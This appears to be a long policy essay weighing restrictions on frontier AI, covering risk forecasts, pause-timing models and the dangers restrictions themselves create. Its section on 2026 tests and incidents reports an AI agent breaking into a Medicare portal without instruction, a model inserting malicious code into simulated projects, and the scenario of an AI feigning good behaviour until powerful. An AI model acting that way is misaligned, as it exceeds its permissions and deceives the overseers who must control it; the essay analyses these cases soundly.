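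Hickman's best example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021 the combined forecast on Metaculus was a 34% chance of invasion before 2023. It rose to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. Forecasters had no close precedent, but they could follow news of the crisis as it developed and learned the outcome within months. Extinction forecasts have neither advantage to the same degree, and no one could score one that came true.

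She also argues that forecasts show what would change people's minds. In her example, a sceptic gives AI catastrophe a one in a million chance and an AI-enabled attack that shuts down the American power grid for a day a 1% chance. After such an attack, the sceptic would raise the chance of catastrophe to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of an attack that would raise the risk to one in a thousand implies a total risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original estimate. If anything, the error supports her case, since nobody could have found it if the sceptic had said only that catastrophe was very unlikely.

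*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes a way to give numerical forecasts without hiding how much is unknown. Its example is a die with a star on one face, two blank faces and three faces that nobody has seen. The evidence supports a star on one face in six, counts against it on two in six, and leaves three in six unknown. An expert on AI could likewise report the evidence for a catastrophe, the evidence against it and the remaining ignorance as three numbers that add up to one. A forecast of 25% could mean 0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance, or it could mean 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance. The difference should matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to use force.

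Lohn applies this approach to the hazard, but it would suit the restriction even better. Officials could ask how strong the evidence is that a measure would lower the risk, how strong the evidence is that it would raise it, and how much is unknown. If the measure's effect on the risk were almost entirely unknown, it would fail the clarity requirement, regardless of what forecasters said about extinction.

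### Tests and incidents in 2026

The best direct evidence about AI concerns its capabilities. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, described a test on its hardest simulated company network yet in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Its earlier networks had contained a weak path for models to find, but this one had none. Two OpenAI models broke in during every completed run, without human help, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 successes out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing.

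Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the conditions that favoured the attacker: the testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company with alert defenders might have stopped the attack. Still, no model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April. These results make it hard to call dangerous hacking ability speculative. The claims that AI could also disable a country's power grid, or outmanoeuvre governments trying to shut it down, are still extrapolations.

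There is now a real case of control failure. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, was assigned to research medical spending. On 19 June 2026, after failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it retrieved both public and non-public data. It also read parts of the server's program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or kept access to the server.

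Nobody had told the agent to break in, so this was a failure of control in the ordinary sense. But it was far from the failure people fear most, in which a system resists correction or permanently escapes its developers. The agent was also an internal one that lacked the safeguards OpenAI normally puts on public models, so the case is better evidence of what unguarded agents may do than of how the products people use behave.

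Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports that the model created fake identities and slipped malicious code into simulated open-source projects that other programmers would have used. The 29.2% rate depends on the situations the testers chose, so it doesn't estimate how often the model would do this in real use.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within the limits it is given. This may well be true, but the risk could still have risen. If a new model breaks the rules half as often as the old one but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected damage is five times as high.

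The evidence on misuse is also mixed. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a criminal can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 59%. Real attempts would not be independent, however, and OpenAI also monitors suspicious accounts.

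It is much less clear how a failure would become a catastrophe. The forecasters' threshold for a catastrophe is the death of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, while the Medicare breach injured nobody as far as anyone knows. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. Tests of AI models mainly measure the threat. Vulnerability and consequence depend on hospitals, armies, power companies and governments, and nobody can fully rehearse how they would respond to a powerful hostile system.

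*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that people cannot even list all the ways frontier AI might cause a disaster, so probabilities lose much of their meaning. It proposes that analysts construct detailed scenarios and then estimate the losses and probabilities for each. Such scenarios can help defenders find weak points in a hospital or a power grid. But they would not satisfy the European court that upheld the antibiotics ban, because the court required scientific support, not just an imaginable route to harm.

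### Does slower progress mean less risk?

The expert panel's figures seem to offer some evidence that the restriction itself would help. The median expert gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 if progress is rapid and 1% if it is slow, so a law that turned rapid progress into slow progress might appear to remove four-fifths of the risk.

That conclusion does not follow. The experts were picturing worlds in which progress happens to be slow for everyone, perhaps because the technology proves difficult, whereas a law might slow only the companies that obey it. Alexander's example of a conditional forecast is how a Democratic win in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A party might win because the economy is already weak, in which case a crash would be more likely after its victory but not caused by it. No one yet knows whether AI forecasters are any good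 at such questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) presents conditional forecasts by AI models as a way to study how policies affect catastrophic risk. To forecast a policy's effect, the forecasters would need to consider a particular law, including how companies would evade it and how other countries would respond, but the question about slow and rapid progress doesn't require them to do so.

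Governments have started to act, which may eventually produce better evidence. On 12 June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the United States ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order shows that a state is willing to cut off access to a model soon after its release. To learn whether such orders reduce harm, researchers would have to compare misuse with and without them. They could do this for fraud or hacking, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened.

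For now, the evidence best supports restrictions whose mechanism is narrow and testable. A rule that public models must keep their hacking safeguards is supported by measured refusal rates, and it targets a capability that testers have demonstrated. A halt to all frontier training depends on reasoning about what future systems would do and how rival developers would react. That reasoning may be right, but the tests of 2026 confirm only its early steps.

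### Measures that help at any level of risk

Governments can avoid part of the dispute by choosing measures that are worthwhile even if the risk is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor favour such measures, and the Federation of American Scientists also looks for policies that would work in several possible futures. It suggests building technical expertise in government, testing AI systems, reporting incidents, and strengthening hospitals and computer networks.

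This works well as a minimum. A hospital with better computer security is also safer from human hackers, so the money is not wasted if AI proves harmless. But one of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high. A package of such measures that removed 5% of the risk would lower a 0.38% chance of catastrophe to about 0.36%, and few people would demand more. The same package would lower a 25% chance only to 23.75%, which almost nobody would find acceptable.

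The requirement that a policy must help even if the risk is negligible is also less neutral than it sounds, because it rules out every measure whose only benefit is preventing the catastrophe. The choice of policy then depends on the lowest estimate of the risk. The federation's list is broader and includes delaying wide access to capabilities that favour attackers. The federation's report received funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on AI, but the list's breadth is consistent with the report's aim of taking several views of AI seriously.

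### Rules triggered by agreed evidence

Another approach is to agree in advance on what evidence would trigger a restriction. Someone who thinks AI is safe might accept such a rule because they expect it never to apply, and someone who is worried might accept it as better than nothing. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that policymakers ask what evidence would support or challenge a claimed risk, whether that evidence is likely to arrive in time, and whether anyone can collect it sooner.

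OpenAI's safety framework contains a trigger of this sort, though a company set it rather than a government. According to OpenAI, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. It later rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical and launched it with safeguards, which shows that a trigger's effect depends on the action it requires.

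A rule's wording also determines who bears the burden of proof. The developer bears it if the rule applies when nobody can rule out a danger, but the regulator bears it if the rule applies only when tests have demonstrated the danger. The two rules could take effect months apart. Even after the Zero Energy results, a company could argue that a network without active defenders is not a hardened target.

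Timing is another weakness. Zero Energy took five months to build and secure, and the Astra models solved it the first time the institute tested them. Constantin quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, who wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." A government relying on the test for early warning would have had much less notice than it expected.

Capability tests also do not settle the main disagreement between the two sides. A sceptic can accept every result from Zero Energy and still believe that developers will keep control of their systems, or that society will contain any failure. A trigger based on loss of control, such as repeated cases of agents disabling their own monitoring, would be more relevant to that disagreement, but it would come later and leave less time to respond.

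### Waiting for a serious accident

The remaining option is to wait until an accident convinces people. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Some forecasters expected such events to lead to protective laws before anything much worse happened.

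The 62% covers all the futures the experts considered possible. This strategy depends on the share of catastrophic futures in which a smaller accident would come first, which could be very different. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, recall the worry that a dangerous system might behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. In that case there would be no warning, however common accidents were in other futures.

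The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggested that preventing small accidents might increase the danger, because people who have seen no harm will not support a ban. On this view, it could be better to let accidents happen and use them to win support. In response, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to knowingly allow serious harm for a benefit that may never come. They also think that companies would describe a small accident as a fault they can fix, while an accident too large to dismiss might come too late. They propose drawing on public anger about jobs lost to automation instead. That might produce enough votes for a ban, but losing a job to a computer is not evidence that computers will kill anyone, so it would not make the reduction in catastrophic risk any clearer.

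The Medicare breach suggests that even a minor accident can prompt a government to act. According to Information Age, it led to a task force and a rapid review, and strengthened the Australian government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. But OpenAI's security team only documented the accident almost two months after it happened, following a review of billions of test and training runs. The company took another month to email the agency responsible for Medicare, where nobody noticed the message for a day and a half.

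## How is net benefit worked out?

Even if there is good evidence that a restriction would make AI safer, the restriction may not be worth having, because it may create other dangers. Air strikes on a rogue data centre might stop a superintelligence that would have killed everyone, but they might also start a war between nuclear powers. The narrow version of the net benefit requirement counts only risks and can be written as a short inequality.

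### The narrow version as an inequality

Let *h* be the probability of catastrophe from the restricted activity, and *e* the share of that probability that the restriction averts. Let *c* be the probability of catastrophe that the restriction adds, and *s* how bad that added catastrophe would be relative to the one the restriction is meant to prevent. The restriction passes when

*e* × *h* > *s* × *c*.

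The left side is the *p* × *r* used earlier, except that *r* could be negative if a ban backfired. Here, any harm from backfiring is counted in *c*, so *e* is never below zero.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI development has a 5% chance (*h*) of causing human extinction, and that a pause would avert 20% of that risk. The pause also adds a 0.5% chance of an equally bad catastrophe, so *s* is 1. It averts one percentage point of risk and adds half a point, so it passes. If it averts only 8% of the risk, perhaps because most of the work moves abroad, the benefit drops to 0.4 points and it fails. Even if it averts 20%, it fails when *h* is below 2.5%, since a fifth of 2.5% is 0.5%. Two people can therefore agree about the pause's effects but disagree about whether to impose it, because one puts *h* at 2% and the other at 3%. Expert forecasts of *h* fall on both sides of 2.5%.

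The value of *s* is partly a moral judgement. If the added catastrophe is a war that kills a tenth of humanity, *s* is 0.1 for someone who only counts deaths, and the pause would pass with any *c* below 10%. Someone who cares mostly about humanity's long-term future would set *s* lower still, because the survivors could rebuild. It is harder to assign a value to a permanent worldwide dictatorship. Some people would set *s* well below 1 because everybody is still alive, while others would set it above 1 because everybody would be alive to suffer under it.

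### When does the size of the hazard matter?

Rearranging the inequality gives *s* × *c* / *e* as the smallest hazard that justifies a restriction. If the restriction adds no risk, this minimum is zero, and any reduction passes, however small *h* is.

If a restriction can backfire only by moving the same work to less careful developers, we can also tell whether it has a net benefit without forecasting the probability of extinction. The risk it adds is then a multiple of the original hazard *h*, say 0.1 × *h*, so *h* cancels when we compare the risk added with the risk averted. A restriction that averts 20% of the hazard and adds back 10% passes whether the hazard is one in ten or one in a million. We still need to know how careful the other developers are.

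A war over enforcement is different because it could happen even if AI would have been harmless. Its probability does not shrink when *h* does, so the restriction is worth it only if *h* is above some minimum. Not knowing the size of a speculative hazard therefore matters most for restrictions whose own dangers have little to do with AI.

The inequality also shows how the two requirements are connected. Net benefit requires the inequality to hold at the best estimates, and clarity can be read as requiring it to hold across most of the plausible values. Suppose that for the same pause, *h* could be 1%, 5% or 20%, *e* could be 5%, 20% or 40%, and *c* could be 0.1%, 0.5% or 1.5%. The pause has a net benefit at the middle values, but it passes in only 16 of the 27 combinations, which is hardly "reasonably clear".

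A duty to report incidents that averts between 1% and 3% of the hazard and adds at most 0.005 percentage points of risk would pass the net benefit test across the whole range of estimates. In the worst case, the hazard is 1% and the duty averts 1% of it, or 0.01 percentage points, which is still twice the most it could add. The duty passes even though it averts only a tenth as much risk as the pause at the middle values.

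One weakness of this reading is that somebody has to choose the ranges. An opponent who insists that *h* might be 0.01% can make almost any restriction fail in a large share of the combinations, and a supporter can do the reverse. Counting combinations also treats them all as equally likely. The exercise can still show which number a dispute depends on.

### How long should a pause last?

The effects of a pause build up over time, whereas the analysis so far has treated a restriction as a single decision with fixed effects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* advises world leaders to weigh the risks and benefits of pauses of different lengths. One way to do this is to ask, at each date, whether another year of delay would avert more risk than it adds.

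The philosopher Nick Bostrom became known for arguing that preventing extinction matters far more than speeding up technology, because so many people could live in the future. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only what would be best for people alive now. He compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases.

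Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. He also assumes that after a successful launch, everyone would have the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, and so would live about 1,400 more years on average. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40. If a successful launch added only 20 years to the average life, that chance would have to be below 33%.

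Waiting is a third option. Let *h* now be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and suppose that safety research shrinks it at a steady rate *g*. Each year before the launch, people die at a rate *m*₀ of 2.5% (one in 40), and afterwards at a rate *m*₁ of about 0.07% (one in 1,400). Bostrom's formula for the best launch date then implies that people should keep waiting while

*g* × *h* > *m*₀ × (1 − *h*) − *m*₁.

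The left side is the AI risk that another year of research removes. The right side represents the people who die during that year but would have survived a launch, minus the few who would have died anyway afterwards. Waiting stops being worthwhile when *h* falls to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *g*). The waits below come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column is calculated from this formula.

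| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | Risk at which waiting stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

In the last column, the acceptable level of risk depends on how fast the risk is falling. If research removes half the risk every year, it's worth waiting until the risk is about 3%. If research removes 1% of the risk a year, people now alive do best if launch happens when the chance of death is 69%, since most of them would die before it fell much further.

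The best wait also depends heavily on how people value future years. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait is zero in the basic model. It becomes 29 years if people discount the future at 3% a year, zero again if life after a launch is also twice as good, and 4.4 years if each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before. None of these assumptions is unreasonable, so I would not put much weight on any single figure.

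### Is it better to pause early or late?

Bostrom also considers a more realistic case in which safety research speeds up once a superintelligence is ready to deploy, because researchers can study the actual system. That favours developing it quickly and then pausing for a few months to a few years before full deployment.

The economist Li Gan reaches nearly the opposite result in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). In Gan's analysis, a month of delay is worthwhile when the safety knowledge gained, multiplied by the danger still ahead, exceeds the danger during the pause. Gan applies this to an 18-month period of rapid progress that has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe at full speed. These figures are based on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, not on measurements. A one-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by about three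 percentage points. From around month 16, a pause adds more danger than it removes, because the existing model is already dangerous and little development remains for new knowledge to make safer.

The two models differ mainly in when they treat AI as dangerous. Bostrom's basic model puts all of the AI risk in the launch, so the only harm from keeping a finished system in the laboratory is the ordinary deaths that continue outside. Gan assumes that a powerful model is dangerous for every month that it operates, paused or not. When Gan also assumes that research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, and that half of any early knowledge goes out of date, the best time for a year-long pause moves from the start to about month nine. Nobody knows which assumptions are right, but both models imply that a pause in which researchers learn nothing usually makes things worse. A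 government that stops development without funding safety research would therefore have trouble defending the delay.

### Carlsmith's arithmetic for one more year

Carlsmith accepts the structure of Bostrom's argument but thinks it supports a longer delay. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, which is 0.75%. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, at 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. Even if a safe superintelligence would prevent all these deaths and remove the other existential risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks this would be easy for at least a few years, while researchers are solving the easier problems, though perhaps not for decades.

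He also thinks Bostrom's 2.5% death rate is too high. If the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, lowering the death rate to 0.75% raises the best wait under Bostrom's formula from eight months to about 11 years.

Neither rate is quite right. Bostrom gets 2.5% by dividing one by the 40 years that the average person has left, which would be correct if people died at the same rate at every age. But most people alive today are young enough that they are unlikely to die soon, so Carlsmith's rate fits the first few years of a delay much better. The rate would rise as those people aged, so the best wait is somewhat shorter than 11 years, though still much longer than eight months.

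Carlsmith also criticises supporters of a pause who think a long delay is worthwhile even if the AI risk is 1% or less, whatever the rate of safety progress. If the whole risk is 1%, a delay can reduce it by at most one percentage point. Other existential risks, at 0.1% a year, would cancel that benefit in 10 years, and ordinary deaths, at 0.75% a year, would cancel it in 16 months. He also objects to conditions for ending a pause that demand something like a formal proof of safety, because the last small reduction in AI risk might take decades.

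These calculations are all for an ideal pause that everybody obeys and that ends when it should. A real pause could add other dangers to *c*, and Carlsmith and Bostrom both consider that the harder problem.

### How much do future generations count?

The range from 0.1 to 1 percentage point is wide because it covers two moral views. Suppose another year of delay would lower the AI risk from 10% to 9.5%. That reduction is smaller than the 0.75% of people now alive who will die in the meantime, so somebody who cares only about their survival should launch, but it is larger than the 0.1% risk of another existential catastrophe, so somebody who cares mainly about whether humanity has a future should wait. Carlsmith gives future generations a lot of weight and calls ignoring them "a morally glaring omission".

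Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes the same complaint more angrily. He adds that Bostrom misdescribes even the people alive today, since few of them would accept a substantial chance of dying in 2030 to live to 1,000, and many care about what happens after they die. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected to Bostrom's surgery comparison because a patient gets to decide whether to have the operation. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the restriction to existing people all things considered, and that he was working out what one plausible part of a larger moral view implies.

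That is a fair defence of writing the paper, but it limits what anyone can conclude from it. Bostrom notes that the probability of doom in his model could equally be the expected fraction of people killed. A 97% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97% of people chosen at random are therefore equivalent in the model. But in the second case, 240 million people would survive and could have children.

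Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational even from the standpoint of humanity's future. Delay is also dangerous for humanity, though less so than for its individual members.

The essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that future generations should count for little here, for two reasons. First, nobody can predict the effects of a policy over millions of years. Second, AI systems that destroyed humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own, whereas an asteroid strike would leave the future empty. The first reason is stronger, because most people who want humanity to survive would not be consoled by a machine civilisation, and nobody knows whether its members would be conscious. But even the first reason is weaker for extinction than for most policies, because we can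 predict that after extinction there will be no more people.

### Adding forgone benefits

The wide version of the requirement, which counts deaths from a delayed cure as forgone benefits, needs two more terms:

*e* × *h* > *s* × *c* + *b* + *l*.

*b* stands for the benefits people forgo and *l* for the liberty they lose, each as a fraction of the loss from the catastrophe. In the invented example, the pause averted one percentage point of extinction risk and added half a point. Suppose it lasts a year, and that AI would have prevented every death in that year. Then *b* is 0.75%, the right side is 1.25%, and the pause fails. If AI would have prevented only a third of the deaths, *b* is 0.25% and the pause passes. If AI would have prevented every death, but extinction counts as ten times worse than eight billion deaths because of the people who would never be born, *b* is 0.075% and the pause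 also passes.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* gives two verdicts of this kind. Its author would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. Counting only deaths among people now alive, the one-year delay would lose up to 60 million lives and save 800 million in expectation, while the ten-year delay would lose up to 600 million and save 80 million. Both verdicts fit Carlsmith's figures, so the disagreement is about the facts. The author thinks that the risk is very low and that delay would barely reduce it, because aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer through use rather than through pauses. But that approach, like Mill's poison register, only works if people survive to investigate what went wrong.

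Lives saved can be compared directly with lives lost, but other benefits are harder to compare. Gan considers a company that devotes its first year entirely to safety research and then gives that research all the computing power it can spare. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even if the research is about 30% less productive than Gan's scenario assumes, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. Gan reports both figures without converting one into the other. Hardly anyone would need a conversion to judge a 67-point reduction in risk, but if the reduction were a tenth of a point, the verdict would depend completely on the conversion.

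### Is liberty a cost or a limit?

The inequality counts lost liberty as a harm, like the loss of a medicine. One problem is that this harm comes out far too small to affect the result. Suppose a pause stops 100,000 researchers from doing their chosen work for five years, and each of those years is as bad for them as losing a tenth of a year of life. The total loss is 50,000 years of life. Eight billion people with 40 years left each have 320 billion years between them, so *l* is about 0.00002%.

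Loss of liberty affects the sum only when a restriction affects nearly everyone. Carlsmith worries that making sure nobody was secretly improving AI algorithms would take a frightening amount of surveillance. If five years of it made everyone's life 5% worse, the loss would be two billion years of life, or about 0.6%. The pause in the example would then fail the net benefit requirement, even without any forgone benefits.

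Suppose a government could lower the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point by locking up the 1,000 best AI researchers for ten years, though none of them has broken a law. The researchers would lose at most 10,000 years of life, and everyone else would gain an expected 3.2 million. The policy satisfies the inequality, but most people would think it wrong even if they accepted the arithmetic.

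Nozick would explain that rights are limits on what anyone may do to other people, even for an excellent purpose, rather than goods to add up. But if these limits never give way, a state may not detain one innocent person for a day even to prevent the end of the world, and few people believe that. Nozick left open whether the limits might give way to avert a moral catastrophe. If they do, someone has to decide how bad the alternative must be, and it isn't obvious whether a 1% chance of extinction is bad enough.

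Only some liberties set a limit of this kind. The case for one is strong for freedom from imprisonment without wrongdoing and for the freedom to criticise the government's AI policy, but weak for the freedom to train a model of any size, especially if the training endangers strangers. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* appeals to a presumption of liberty but would still accept a one-year delay for a large enough reduction in risk. It therefore gives the freedom to innovate considerable weight but allows other benefits to outweigh it.

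Limits can also apply to developers. Häggström thinks nobody should launch a superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. If he is right, doing so would be wrong even if Bostrom's calculations supported it, and a state that prevented the launch would be enforcing this limit without breaking one itself.

A government could use both ideas by first ruling out measures that violate basic rights, then weighing the liberty lost under the remaining measures. It would need the first step mainly to protect small groups, because summing the lost liberty across people gives a lot of protection to a liberty that eight billion people use but almost none to one that only 1,000 researchers use.

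## What new risks can restrictions create?

The earlier examples used an invented figure, half a percentage point, for the danger that the pause added. Real restrictions also create dangers, and in a few cases researchers have tried to count the resulting deaths.

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener supplied much of the vocabulary in *Risk versus Risk* (1995), a book about health and environmental policy. They weigh the target risk, which is the hazard officials want to reduce, against the countervailing risks that a measure creates. They also ask whether the new harm is of the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. If a ban on AI training led to a war, for example, the harm would be of a different kind. If the war was fought mainly in one country, its citizens could ask why they should suffer for everyone else's safety.

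### Deaths after nuclear shutdowns

After the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Germany closed more than half of its nuclear capacity within a few years. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha applied machine learning to hourly power plant records to estimate how the electricity system would have run without the closures. Coal plants and imports mostly replaced the lost nuclear power. They estimated that the closures cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly because pollution from fossil fuels shortened people's lives. Their 2019 working paper had estimated about $12 billion a year, so the figure is far from exact.

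The closures also removed the risk of an accident at the closed reactors. If a severe accident would cost €300 billion, the closures were worthwhile only if those reactors would otherwise have had one every 40 to 100 years or so. The world's 400 or so reactors have had two such accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 70 years. The conclusion that the closures did more harm than good therefore holds across a wide range of possible costs. It might not hold for a different substitute, because wind farms would have caused far fewer deaths than coal plants. A later preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, covers all 17 plants closed since 2011 and also finds that the closures increased carbon emissions.

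The evidence from Japan is weaker. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) examined what happened after all of Japan's reactors stopped. Power companies burned fossil fuels instead, electricity prices rose, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. The paper concluded that ending nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the Fukushima accident.

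A research brief by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) gives the figures behind this comparison. Doctors could not yet directly attribute any radiation deaths to the accident, but projections put the eventual total at 130. The evacuation caused an estimated 1,232 deaths. Deaths from higher prices would exceed the combined total of 1,362 in four years, but only if the results held for the whole country. That would take about 340 deaths a year, or roughly one in 3,700 deaths in Japan. An effect that small could easily depend on the choice of statistical model. A later version of the paper's abstract leaves out the comparison.

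The comparison should also use the number of deaths from future accidents that the closures prevented, because closing the reactors could not bring back anyone who had died in 2011. Most of the 1,232 evacuation deaths belong on the other side of the comparison, because they came from the response to the accident rather than from radiation. Some evacuation was probably necessary, but it was a preventive measure that created its own risk.

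These two cases show that a well-meant restriction can kill people, and that the number of deaths depends mostly on what replaces the restricted activity. They do not show how often restrictions backfire, because researchers had good reason to study shutdowns that looked like mistakes. Economists could estimate the German deaths because they already knew a good deal about what coal smoke does to people, but nobody has comparable knowledge of what would replace restricted AI work.

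### Emergency powers and control over chips

Much of the worry about AI restrictions is about the power they would give to whoever enforces them. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) discuss "response risk", the danger that comes from how people respond to a hazard. They argue that the more people fear a threat, the easier it is to justify emergency powers, and that fear of extinction could justify extreme ones. Governments often keep such powers after the emergency has passed. For example, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and US agencies later relied on it for some of the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013.

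Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent, because they too threatened much of humanity. The United States gave the president sole power to launch them and built a system of secrecy that weakened democratic control of the military. Cremer and Kemp doubt that the secrecy did much to stop the weapons from spreading. They also cite a study that found more people died in natural disasters where governments used more emergency powers, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. But governments may use more powers when a response is already going badly, so the powers may not have caused the extra deaths.

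In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, the blogger thedavidsj raises a similar worry about proposals to control the world's AI chips. The controls would have to be severe to work, and the chips are extremely valuable, so whoever ran the system would hold enormous power. A politician could use that power to stay in office permanently. The result might be worse than extinction, because it could involve vast suffering.

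Separating dangerous uses of AI chips from the countless legitimate ones would mean looking at what people do with the chips, according to thedavidsj, who advised the American government on chip exports. After months of searching for a technical method that would protect legitimate users' privacy, thedavidsj concluded that there was probably none. Supporters of chip controls often compare chips to uranium, which governments already track, but thedavidsj argues that the comparison fails. Large amounts of uranium have only two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can check a power station without watching the people who use its electricity.

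Carlsmith is less worried about regulators within one country. The American aviation authority certifies aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could likewise approve or reject a model without controlling it. Rival countries would find it much harder to keep these roles separate. The United States might have to reveal its methods to an international body to show that its next model is safe, and it would expect the body's Chinese experts to pass those methods on. The countries might then share everything in a single project, or the strongest country might make the decisions alone. In both cases the people deciding whether an AI system was safe would also control it. The surveillance needed to police research on algorithms would add to their power.

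Cremer and Kemp themselves offer a good reply. They are not against bans, and mainly criticize the idea that humanity must keep developing dangerous technology and then watch everybody to prevent its misuse. They ask why people who fear extinction so often dismiss the simpler option of not building the technology. After the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, countries agreed in 1976 to ban the use of weather as a weapon. The treaty seems to have curtailed research without any mass surveillance. AI is a harder case because it is worth far more to its developers than artificial rain was to armies, but the example shows that a ban does not always require a police state.

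The danger also depends on how severe the controls are. thedavidsj accepts some export controls and rules that make sellers check who their customers are. A rule covering a few dozen very large data centres gives officials much less power over ordinary people than one covering every chip.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can use its power over an AI company for purposes unrelated to catastrophic risk, as the United States did in 2026. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

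Courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company made the request on 13 October. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

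The government could reply that any customer may refuse a supplier who wants a say in how it uses the product. But a designation goes further than declining to buy, and Anthropic's request concerned the kind of surveillance that critics of AI restrictions fear. If the Pentagon had also controlled a licence that Anthropic needed to operate, it could have threatened the whole company rather than part of its business.

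However, the government did all this without any AI licensing law, so such a law would add to a power the state already has over developers. A well-written law might even limit that power by listing the grounds on which officials may refuse a licence and letting companies appeal to a court. The California ruling shows that judges will sometimes protect a developer, but the appeals ruling suggests they are less willing to do so when the government cites national security.

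### When one country holds back and another does not

Carlsmith also considers several ways a restriction could help a more dangerous developer catch up. Democracies might regulate their own companies while authoritarian states do not. An international pause might give the country that is behind time to close the gap, especially if better algorithms let it use fewer chips. The leading country might also have to share its methods so that others could check its safety claims. If AI gives its owner lasting military dominance, a small delay could lead to permanent authoritarian rule. Carlsmith thinks that advocates of AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off.

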